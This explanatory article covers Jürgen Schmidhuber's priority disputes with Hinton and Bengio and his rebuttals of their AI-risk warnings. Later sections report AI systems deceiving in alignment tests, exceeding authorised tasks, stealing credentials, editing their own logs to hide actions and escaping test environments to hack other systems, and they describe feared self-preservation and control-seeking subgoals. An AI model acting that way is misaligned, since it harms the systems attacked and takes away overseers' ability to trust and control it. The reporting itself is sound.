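# Jürgen Schmidhuber's response to Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's 2023 warnings about AI

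## The three researchers and their dispute over credit before 2023

Jürgen Schmidhuber, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who spent decades working on neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of today's AI systems. In spring 2023 Hinton and Bengio warned publicly that AI might escape human control, and Schmidhuber publicly disagreed. Since at least 2015 he had accused both men, along with the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, of taking credit for ideas that he and others had published earlier. A quarrel like this, over who first published an idea and whom later authors should cite for it, is called a priority dispute.

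Schmidhuber, a German born in Munich in 1963, is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network for sequences such as speech and text. He and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published it in 1997. Google, Amazon and Apple later used LSTM for voice recognition, according to Analytics India Magazine. At the start of 2023 he was a scientific director of IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, and ran the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia.

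Hinton began his graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, when neural networks were "in disrepute", as Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* recounts; Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book criticising an early kind of network three years before. His best-known papers are a 1986 paper on training networks and a 2012 paper on recognising images. In 2019 he was a vice-president and engineering fellow at Google, according to U of T News's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer in deep learning*. In early 2023 he worked at Google and was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He left Google that spring.

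Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in the same city. He did early work on neural networks that model language and co-wrote the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, an idea Schmidhuber later claimed to have had first.

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave its 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Schmidhuber got no share. ACM's president said in the announcement, which DFKI reposted as *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*, that the three had "laid the foundation" for recent advances. Schmidhuber had been contesting that view for four years.

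### Neural networks and backpropagation

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and sends the result through a fixed function to the next layer. A new network has random weights and its outputs are useless. To train it, one feeds it examples, measures the error $E$ between its outputs and the right answers, and changes every weight $w$ slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

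$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the derivative $\partial E/\partial w$ measures how much the error changes when that one weight changes a little.

The hard part is getting the derivative for every weight at a reasonable cost. One could nudge each weight in turn and run the network again, but a network with a million weights would then need a million runs for a single step. Backpropagation gets all the derivatives from one forward pass and one backward pass. Suppose a weight $w$ affects the output $h$ of some unit, which affects the network's output $y$, which determines the error. The chain rule of calculus gives

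$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

The first two factors are the same for every weight that feeds into $h$, so the algorithm computes them once, working back from the error through the layers, and reuses them.

Credit assignment is the general problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to the result. Schmidhuber has made a motto of the term, which can also mean giving researchers credit for their work. He opened his 2015 attack on Hinton, Bengio and LeCun with the line "Machine learning is the science of credit assignment", and he was still using it at the end of 2022.

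### The 2015 critique

In May 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a survey, "Deep Learning", in *Nature*. The next month Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, objected that the three "heavily cite each other" and leave out the pioneers. ("Deep learning conspiracy" was the trio's own joking name for themselves.) His rule for such cases was that an inventor gets credit for inventing, a popularizer gets credit for popularizing, and anyone who reinvents something and later finds out must at least say so then.

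Schmidhuber then makes nine complaints. The first is that the survey never mentions Alexey Ivakhnenko, who with a colleague published a working learning method for deep networks in 1965 and by 1971 had described a network with eight layers. The third is that the survey credits a group around its own authors with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006, although others had used them for decades. Every complaint from the fourth on cites work from Schmidhuber's own laboratory, such as its layered networks of the early 1990s, its LSTM speech recognisers of 2007 and its image recogniser that beat humans in a 2011 traffic-sign contest. This makes the critique easy to dismiss as self-promotion, but whether the complaints about Ivakhnenko and backpropagation are correct does not depend on who made them.

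Schmidhuber traces backpropagation through a long line of researchers. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson derived a continuous form of the method around 1960 for control problems, such as steering a vehicle along the best path. Stuart Dreyfus rederived it in 1962 using only the chain rule. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, published the efficient modern version with computer code. His thesis examined how the rounding error at each step of a long calculation affects the final result, which requires the same backward sweep of derivatives used to train a neural network. Paul Werbos discussed related ideas in his 1974 thesis and, by Schmidhuber's account, published the first application to neural networks in 1982. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method famous. Schmidhuber complains that it cited none of the inventors, and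 that the 2015 survey cited Werbos's thesis but still not Linnainmaa.

LeCun thought a point-by-point rebuttal was pointless. His general answer is reported second-hand in a Chinese blog post titled *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, so the wording is not his. According to the post, he argued that people who had the chain rule had not thereby invented backpropagation, because they did not see what it could do for machine learning and did not get it to work there. He conceded that a few had thought of training machines this way, but said they had not managed it either. Schmidhuber treats the algorithm itself as the invention, whatever its first use, while LeCun thinks the invention includes knowing what the algorithm is good for.

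### Goodfellow, Bengio and "artificial curiosity"

LeCun was blunter in November 2016, when he told *The New York Times* that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition and keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve". He added that Schmidhuber stood up at the end of every talk to claim credit for the work just presented, generally without justification. Schmidhuber later replied that LeCun had not given "a single example".

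About a week after the article appeared, Schmidhuber interrupted Ian Goodfellow at a crowded session of NIPS, the field's main conference. Goodfellow is the first author of the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks (GANs), and Schmidhuber said he had done very similar work long before. Most of the community sided with Goodfellow, Analytics India Magazine reports. Schmidhuber's claim also concerns Bengio, because he is the last of the paper's eight authors and the work came out of his university.

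A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an output such as an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image $x$, either a real one from the training data or a generated one, and outputs $D(x)$, the estimated probability that the image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the two to counterfeiters and police. The training objective is

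$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, first over real images and then over noise. Training pushes $D$ to make $V$ large, by giving real images high scores and generated ones low scores. It pushes $G$ to make $V$ small, by producing images that $D$ scores as real. Mathematicians call this a minimax game. If both networks had unlimited capacity, Goodfellow and colleagues proved, the best generator would reproduce the distribution of the data exactly, and $D$ would then output ½ for every image.

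Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme also has two networks with opposed objectives. A controller $C$ acts on an environment, and a world model $M$ predicts what the environment will do in response. Training reduces $M$'s prediction errors, while $C$ is rewarded for those errors. The scheme is called "artificial curiosity" because $C$ learns to bring about events that $M$ cannot yet predict, and moves on to others once $M$ has learned them.

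*Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) obtains a GAN by restricting this scheme. $C$ acts only once per trial, its only input is internal noise, and its action is an image. In a fixed share of trials, a real image from the training set replaces the one $C$ produced. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to the training set and 0 otherwise. $M$ now has only this bit to predict and serves as the discriminator, while $C$ serves as the generator.

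The algebra partly supports his claim. Suppose half the images are real and $M$'s error is the usual logarithmic one, which is $-\log D(x)$ for a real image and $-\log(1-D(x))$ for a generated one. The average error is then $-\tfrac12 V(D,G)$. The discriminator's objective is to maximise $V$, which is the same as minimising this error, and the generator's is to maximise the error. The first version of artificial curiosity used squared errors instead, but so do some later GANs.

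One difference is that Schmidhuber's environment reports whether an image belongs to the training set, while Goodfellow's discriminator estimates where the image came from. This hardly matters for photographs, since a generator almost never reproduces a training picture pixel for pixel, but it does matter in the idealised theory. A perfect $M$ could learn exactly which images are in the set and never err, whereas a perfect $D$ facing a perfect generator can only guess. GANs in practice also depart from the strict game. Early in training, $D$ rejects generated images so confidently that $G$ gets almost no signal to learn from, so Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) presents the pure minimax version as mostly of theoretical interest.

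The purposes differ as well. Artificial curiosity lets an agent explore, using recurrent networks (networks that feed their own earlier outputs back in) and long sequences of actions, while a GAN imitates a fixed collection of data. Schmidhuber takes this as proof that his scheme is more general, which is fair. But picking out the restricted case that produces realistic images is also a contribution, and he credits that step to a 2010 blog post by Olli Niemitalo and to the 2014 paper.

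Schmidhuber's second complaint is narrower, and his case for it is stronger. In 1991 he proposed "predictability minimization", in which one network encodes data as a list of numbers and a second tries to predict each number from the rest. Training the first network to defeat the second makes the numbers statistically independent. The June 2014 preprint of *Generative Adversarial Nets* does not discuss this method. The conference version calls it the most relevant earlier work with competing networks but lists three differences: the networks compete over something different, the method is not a minimax game, and it only assists some other training task. Schmidhuber replies by quoting his 1996 paper, in which the encoder maximises "essentially the same objective function the predictors try to minimize". That is a minimax game, and he adds that there was no other task. His reply does not rebut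 the difference in what the networks compete over. He also concedes that none of the papers on predictability minimization explicitly proposed using it to generate data.

The journal *Neural Networks* published Schmidhuber's paper in 2020. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as answering, "Not the part of the community that counts!" when an interviewer reminded him that the community had sided with Goodfellow. He also said that his peer-reviewed claim stood unchallenged. Peer review can confirm that one scheme contains another as a special case, but it is less suited to deciding how much credit the earlier author should have for the later one.

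The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2017) tried to settle that question with thought experiments. He argued that someone who had every idea in deep learning but could communicate none of them would deserve no credit, because nobody could know it was due. He also argued that if only one other person understood the inventor and explained the ideas to the whole world, the two would deserve equal shares. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later took the other side in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, pointing out that Voltaire spread Newton's discoveries on the Continent without taking anything from Newton's priority. The two positions are closer than they look, because Dettmers gives the explainer a large share of the credit but doesn't justify leaving out the inventor's name.

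### The Honda Prize and Hinton's reply

In 2019 the Honda Foundation gave Hinton its annual prize, and its press release credited him with inventing backpropagation, among other things. Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique in April 2020, listing six "false and/or misleading attributions" and suggesting that Hinton's papers had helped to cause them by not citing earlier work.

This time Hinton answered, on Reddit. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reprinted his reply: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Hinton said Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors in their 1986 paper because they had not known that history. He called press reports that named him as the inventor "completely wrong". He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation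 "could learn interesting internal representations", and said this made the method popular. An internal representation is what the middle layers of a network compute on the way to an answer. Nobody specifies what those layers should detect, and Hinton's point was that training by backpropagation leads them to pick out useful features. He said this would be his last word on the subject. Analytics India Magazine reports that he also thought public debate with Schmidhuber inadvisable.

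Hinton and Schmidhuber therefore agree on who invented backpropagation. Hinton's claim even fits Schmidhuber's 2015 rule that the popularizer gets credit for popularizing. The remaining dispute is over the last part of that rule, the duty to set the record straight afterwards. Hinton did so plainly in 2020, but Schmidhuber can fairly reply that the 2015 survey, written decades after the 1986 paper, was a better place to do it.

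### The Turing Award and the Turing Lecture

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton published their Turing Lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, in July 2021. That year Schmidhuber posted a point-by-point critique of both the lecture and ACM's reasons for giving them the award. In June 2022 he announced a third version on a machine learning mailing list, in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, and asked readers for corrections and further references.

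The four additions he singled out in that message credit Frank Rosenblatt, Kunihiko Fukushima, Shun-ichi Amari, and the physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising, and none concerns his own work. The addition about Amari bears directly on what Hinton had claimed for himself in 2020. In 1967, Amari described a way to train deep networks by gradient descent. According to Schmidhuber, an implementation with Amari's student Saito learned internal representations, at a time when computing cost billions of times more than it does now. If so, Hinton was not the first to train a network that learned such representations, but this does not affect his claim that he demonstrated them clearly and made backpropagation popular by doing so.

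On 29 December 2022, Schmidhuber set out his whole case in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022), a technical report of about 75 pages. It again opens by describing machine learning as the science of credit assignment. The first of the 2023 public warnings about AI came three months later.

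## The warnings of spring 2023 and Schmidhuber's charge of attention-seeking

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. Bengio was the first signatory, according to Fortune. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, but Hinton did not.

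Schmidhuber responded in an opinion piece for the Swiss news site Swissinfo, *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*. He predicted that many researchers, companies and governments would ignore the letter completely. The letter used "we" in saying what should be done, but he saw no "we" that everyone could identify with, and he expected each great power to fear that a rival would carry on in secret. He mentioned that he had signed letters about AI weapons in the past, and he did not comment on anyone's motives. On 28 April he backed another open letter, in which the German non-profit LAION asked the European Parliament not to regulate open-source AI too heavily. Hahn's *Top researchers on the AI Act* lists him among its supporters.

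### Why Hinton left Google

On 1 May *The New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton explained that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that his age, 75, was also part of his reason for leaving. He had no complaint about Google itself, which he thought had been careful until Microsoft built GPT-4 into its search engine and forced Google to move faster.

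Hinton had long assumed that computer models were weaker than the brain, but GPT-4 impressed him with how much it knew for its size. Large language models had at most a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet he estimated that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. This was a rough figure, and at a conference two days later he said a thousand times. He concluded that these networks might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. One objection is that GPT-4 learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge does not show that it learns well. Hinton answered that a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, and that people lose their advantage when compared with a model that has already been trained.

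His other argument was that copies of a network, because they have the same weights, can work through different data on different machines and then share the resulting changes. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Brown quotes him as saying. A person who has learned quantum mechanics, by contrast, has to teach it to someone else slowly, in words.

Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. His immediate worry was that fake images and text would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. In the longer term, he feared systems that set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to a goal people give them. He expected such a system to seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. Taylor (2023) reports that he called this a "nightmare scenario" in a BBC interview.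 He also thought that a system much smarter than people could get its way simply by manipulating them.

Hinton told the *Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. According to The Decoder, he said that nobody should scale these systems up further until they understood whether they could control them. But he also called it naive to expect a halt, because companies compete with each other and so do the United States and China. Schmidhuber didn't expect a pause either.

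### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio gave the fullest account of his change of mind in a blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He says he had known the argument for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future) since reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument but thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he still felt good about his work.

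When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He suspected that its makers had mostly used more computing power and more or better data, without changing anything fundamental. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

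Bengio quantified Hinton's point about copying. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so sending a trillion 16-bit weights that way would take around 13,000 years, while computers can do it in minutes or hours. He inferred that a machine with human-level principles of intelligence would automatically become superhuman.

Most of the dangers he described in early May involved people misusing AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and attempts to destabilise democracies. Later that month he turned to systems that escape control. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* summarises several ways he said this could happen. Someone might deliberately give an AI a destructive goal, or specify a harmless goal badly. An AI might adopt subgoals that achieve its goal but cause too much harm. In the longer run, something like natural selection might favour systems that act selfishly to survive.

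Bengio's blog post also describes his distress. He had begun to doubt whether his research, which aimed to bring machines up to human-level intelligence, "was aligned with my values", and he calls it painful to think that he might have contributed to something very destructive. He mentions a 20-month-old grandchild and says that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away. The BBC reported in a 31 May headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he insists that he never said this to anyone. Fortune quoted him as saying "You could say I feel lost" in the same BBC interview, so the accounts conflict, unless he was objecting only to the headline's link between the word and his life's work.

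### The Statement on AI Risk and the interview

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people had signed it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not LeCun, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

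On 15 June Schmidhuber recorded an interview with *Machine Learning Street Talk* (MLST), a podcast hosted by Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar, who released it in August. He found it "weird" that so many letters were coming out. MLST's show notes, *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, quote his explanation that "some of the guys who are writing these letters, they are just seeking attention". He said they know that AI dystopias attract more attention than documentaries about AI's benefits in healthcare. He added that sixty-year-old weapons technology worried him much more.

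This remark names neither Hinton nor Bengio, and MLST's summary of the conversation does not mention them elsewhere. Taken literally, the remark does not describe them, since they signed letters that other people had organised, and Hinton signed only the second. Schmidhuber may well have used "writing" loosely and had them in mind, but that is an inference. The word "some" also makes the claim very weak, because the pause letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May, and at least one of those people almost certainly wanted attention.

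Schmidhuber had touched on the subject in May, when Hessie Jones interviewed him for *Forbes*. One reader paraphrased him as saying that people who warn about AI mostly want publicity. If the paraphrase is accurate, this charge was broader than the one on the podcast.

### Does the charge fit Hinton and Bengio?

Schmidhuber is right that frightening predictions attract attention. For example, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post, in which he insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt", had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. But people who sincerely believe in a danger also want others to listen, so seeking attention doesn't distinguish honest warners from dishonest ones. To show that the warners were "just" seeking attention, Schmidhuber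 would need other evidence, such as private remarks that contradict their public ones, or a habit of choosing the most dramatic claim over the best-supported one. He offered no such evidence in the remark.

Hinton's conduct in March counts against the charge of attention-seeking. His signature on the pause letter would have made news around the world, but he withheld it because he still worked for Google. His resignation is weaker evidence, because at 75 he gave up less than a younger researcher would have, and leaving brought him more coverage than staying could have. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, made a more damaging criticism. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that she told the Associated Press Hinton should have spoken up during his decade at Google, especially after the company forced out her colleague Timnit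 Gebru in 2020. Her complaint that he said too little when speaking up would have had consequences for him hardly suggests that he craved attention.

The charge fits Bengio less well. He publicly disowned the BBC's headline, which a man who wanted attention for its own sake would have left alone. In early May he told the Associated Press that just saying "We're doomed" would not help, and that he was more optimistic than Hinton. In his blog post, he warns against expressing certainty about doom and admits that his own thinking is probably biased. His distress proves little by itself, because he is the only witness to it and a personal crisis can itself attract attention.

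Both men have kept up their warnings, though in different tones. In January 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio had become more optimistic "by a big margin". Someone using fear to get attention would have little reason to say so. However, his optimism rested on his own new research, and he now runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and depends on people taking the danger seriously. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, by 董, reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not an unreasonable figure.

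### Money and other interests

Others besides Schmidhuber doubted the motives behind the letters. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the Statement might be more industry hype. Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. This suspicion is more serious than attention-seeking, because the companies whose leaders signed had a lot of money at stake, but it is less plausible for the two professors. Bengio had advised Microsoft but never took a job with a large technology company. Hinton had invested in the AI company Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had complained in early May of fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what the models could do, so the investment, if it influenced Hinton, should have made him quieter.

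Signatories also meant different things by signing. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that headlines about extinction surprised him. He says he does not think AI could wipe out humanity and had read the Statement as a call for serious attention without panic. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says it aims to make it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks. If researchers did find such concerns hard to voice, giving a warning had drawbacks for them as well as rewards.

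Schmidhuber had interests of his own, as chief scientist of NNAISENSE, a company in Lugano that aimed to build the first practical general-purpose AI, and as head of the university AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, which he still ran. The pause would probably not have affected a company as small as NNAISENSE, but a public turn against general-purpose AI could have. He also advertises the company in his Swissinfo piece. He says that ChatGPT rests on foundations laid by people who now work there, and that he published a variant of the Transformer, ChatGPT's central component, more than 30 years earlier. Given LeCun's remark about Schmidhuber's obsession with recognition, readers may find it odd that he accused others of wanting attention.

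Schmidhuber and LeCun were on the same side about existential risk, even though LeCun had attacked him more harshly than Hinton or Bengio ever did. This makes it less likely that Schmidhuber's scepticism came from the old dispute over credit.

None of these motives, even if proven, would show who was right about the danger. Let $D$ mean that the danger is real and $W$ that a certain person warns of it. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the danger is real once the warning has come:

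$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not }D\mid W)}=\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid \text{not }D)}\cdot\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}$$

A person who wants only attention would warn whether or not the danger was real. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the warning doesn't change the odds. Proof of that motive would therefore be a reason to ignore the warning, but not evidence that AI is safe. The same goes for reassurance from someone with an AI company to promote. This reasoning applies only to what people say on their own authority. Hinton also argued that copies of a network can share what they learn, and anyone who knows how networks work can check that argument without knowing why he left Google.

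## Schmidhuber's arguments against the fears, from 2023 to 2026

Schmidhuber uses five arguments to reassure people: that nobody can stop AI, that commerce favours AI that is good for people, that hydrogen bombs are more dangerous than AI, that superintelligent AIs will move into space, and that people can raise AIs well, as they raise children. He used most of them in the podcast interview of June 2023 and repeated them in 2024, to the Chinese outlet Jazzyear in July and to an audience of the Spanish bank BBVA in November. MLST released another interview in January 2025 but had filmed it earlier, so it is poor evidence of any later change in his views.

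### Nobody can stop it

Schmidhuber's first argument is that AI can't be stopped because rival countries have different goals, so some would stay out of a moratorium. "You cannot stop it," he told *The Guardian* in 2023, in an interview quoted by Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose threat to humanity?* In June he added that AI could still be "channeled in a very natural way" that benefits humankind, according to MLST.

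By November 2024 Schmidhuber was applying the argument to weapons. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he says that people cannot prevent malicious uses of AI because there is no "us", only eight billion opinions about what is good. He gives the example of the war in Ukraine, where both sides were using drones with AI because it was a matter of life and death for them.

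In 2023 Hinton also thought a halt was unlikely, but he and Schmidhuber disagree about what to do. *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* (Gucia, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Hinton and Bengio had both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely. Schmidhuber may be right that such a ban would fail, but this argument offers no reassurance by itself, because a danger can be real even if nobody can stop it.

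The events of autumn 2026 mostly matched his forecast. OpenAI recounts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently stop for a while, but the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime.

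These pauses do not test whether governments could agree on a longer one. Schmidhuber's favourite comparison, the hydrogen bomb, gives some reason to think they could. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet they agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test and to limit their missiles. But they never ended the arms race, and satellite images reveal the number of missile silos more easily than what a data centre is computing.

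### Buyers want good AI

Schmidhuber's second argument is that commercial pressure favors AI that is good for humans. On the podcast he spoke of "a tremendous bias towards good AI". In November 2024 he argued that the companies doing most of the work on AI want to sell something, that people buy only what they think is good for them, and that the companies therefore compete to make products that are good for people. He said that 5% of AI research goes to weapons and 95% to making human lives easier, but gave no source for either figure.

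This is a reasonable argument about faults that a buyer can see. A translation program that makes many mistakes will lose customers to a better one. The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else, or when a system behaves well until it becomes more capable. Schmidhuber's own example of the drones illustrates the first problem, because armies are customers too, and the drones that serve them well harm the people they attack.

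He also expects commerce to produce machines that nobody would buy for their helpfulness. 田 (2024), in *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, quotes him predicting "enormous commercial pressure" to build robots and factories that can copy and improve themselves, because their owners will become very rich. He expects these machines to spread beyond the reach of humans. So, on his own account, the profit motive that makes today's products useful would also fund systems that ordinary buyers can't influence.

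Bengio warned that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He also thinks independent third parties should examine the companies' safety methods, according to Fortune. Hinton's reply concerns the goals the systems pursue, regardless of what their makers want to sell. He said in September 2026 that the systems' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

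OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports Schmidhuber. It did so because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system pursues the goals its makers intend. Reuters reported the decision in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, which described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A company that shelves a release over such faults either cares about them or expects its customers to. But OpenAI found the faults with its own tests. Buyers might have taken a long time to notice them, and market pressure had not prevented them.

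Other incidents are harder for him to explain. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) describes a large-scale AI cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. She writes that current systems sometimes steal credentials or edit their own logs to hide what they did, even when nobody asked them to. According to a December Reuters account of a Bloomberg report, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Customers can refuse to buy a dangerous product, but these agents did their damage during testing, before any customer could choose.

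### Hydrogen bombs are worse

In June 2023 Schmidhuber said that he was much more worried about 60-year-old technology that could "wipe out civilization within two hours, without any AI". He repeated the comparison in both 2024 interviews. In July he said that a bomb could destroy a big city within seconds. In November he said that this would take milliseconds, and that a nuclear war would destroy "most of civilization" in two hours.

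In the July version, he also qualified his claim, saying that "currently, AI does not pose new existential threats" after conceding that cheap drones had already made AI a weapon. In November he compared the bombs with the AI weapons "currently visible on the horizon". Both claims are about weapons that exist or soon will, and they are hard to dispute because nobody has an AI system that could destroy a city of ten million people in an instant.

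Hinton and Bengio are mostly worried about systems that do not exist yet. The Statement on AI Risk, quoted in full in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), does not rank AI and nuclear war, so someone could sign it and still agree with Schmidhuber about which danger is greater today. Jacob Coxon did rank them when he warned about AI in September 2026, writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger," according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

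A rough calculation shows what a proper comparison would need. Take Hinton's figure of a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. If the chance $p$ were the same every year, then

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 1\%$$

Hydrogen bombs would be the greater danger on this measure only if the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone exceeded 1%. Schmidhuber does not estimate that chance, and the war he describes, which destroys most of civilization, would probably leave survivors. Hinton's figure is also uncertain. Bensinger and colleagues quote him giving 10% over twenty years on one occasion and "more than 50%", with no time limit, in April 2024.

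They disagree partly about how far current AI is from the dangerous kind. Schmidhuber told Jazzyear that making today's language models larger has little to do with general intelligence, which he thinks will come from machines that invent their own experiments, as babies do. In November he added that AI works well only "behind the screen", and that no robot can come to a house and repair its wiring. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, agrees that fundamental pieces are missing, but replies that huge investment has already made AI improve faster than expected. The hacking incidents of 2026 also weaken the point about robots, since breaking into a computer doesn't require a robot.

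Schmidhuber does not think superhuman AI is far off. In November 2024, he said that an AI better than humans at basically everything could "still take months, if not years", and that he wouldn't worry about it. He may have been joking about the months. But since at least 2017 he has expected such machines within a few decades at most, so he cannot dismiss the danger by comparing bombs with the drones of 2024.

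He was less confident in 2011. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an interviewer asked how the risks from AI compared with other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology. Schmidhuber guessed that the risks from AI were "less predictable". That answer fits Hinton's and Bengio's warnings at least as well as it fits the comparison with bombs.

### The AIs will leave for space

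Schmidhuber's fourth argument, the most unusual and the one he has held longest, is that superintelligent AIs will mainly be interested in each other. In 2017 he told the consultancy BCG that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can compete or cooperate with. He said politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He added that people are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them for that reason, and that there are still far more ants than people.

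The same year he gave an Indian newspaper the other half of the argument. The AIs will "emigrate", he says in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), because space has a billion times more sunlight. In July 2024 he said the Earth's biosphere gets less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. This is easy to check. The Earth, with radius $R$, blocks a disc of sunlight, while at the Earth's distance $d$ from the Sun the light has spread over a whole sphere. The Earth's share is

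$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac14\left(\frac{6{,}371\text{ km}}{149{,}600{,}000\text{ km}}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

or about half a billionth. He is right about where the energy is.

It doesn't follow that the machines would leave the Earth alone. They would have to start here, and Schmidhuber describes machines that dig up raw materials, refine them, and build the factories that build more machines. At that stage they would need the same land, metal and power as people. Later, machines that collected most of the Sun's light from orbits closer to it than the Earth's would leave the Earth in the dark, even without any hostility towards people.

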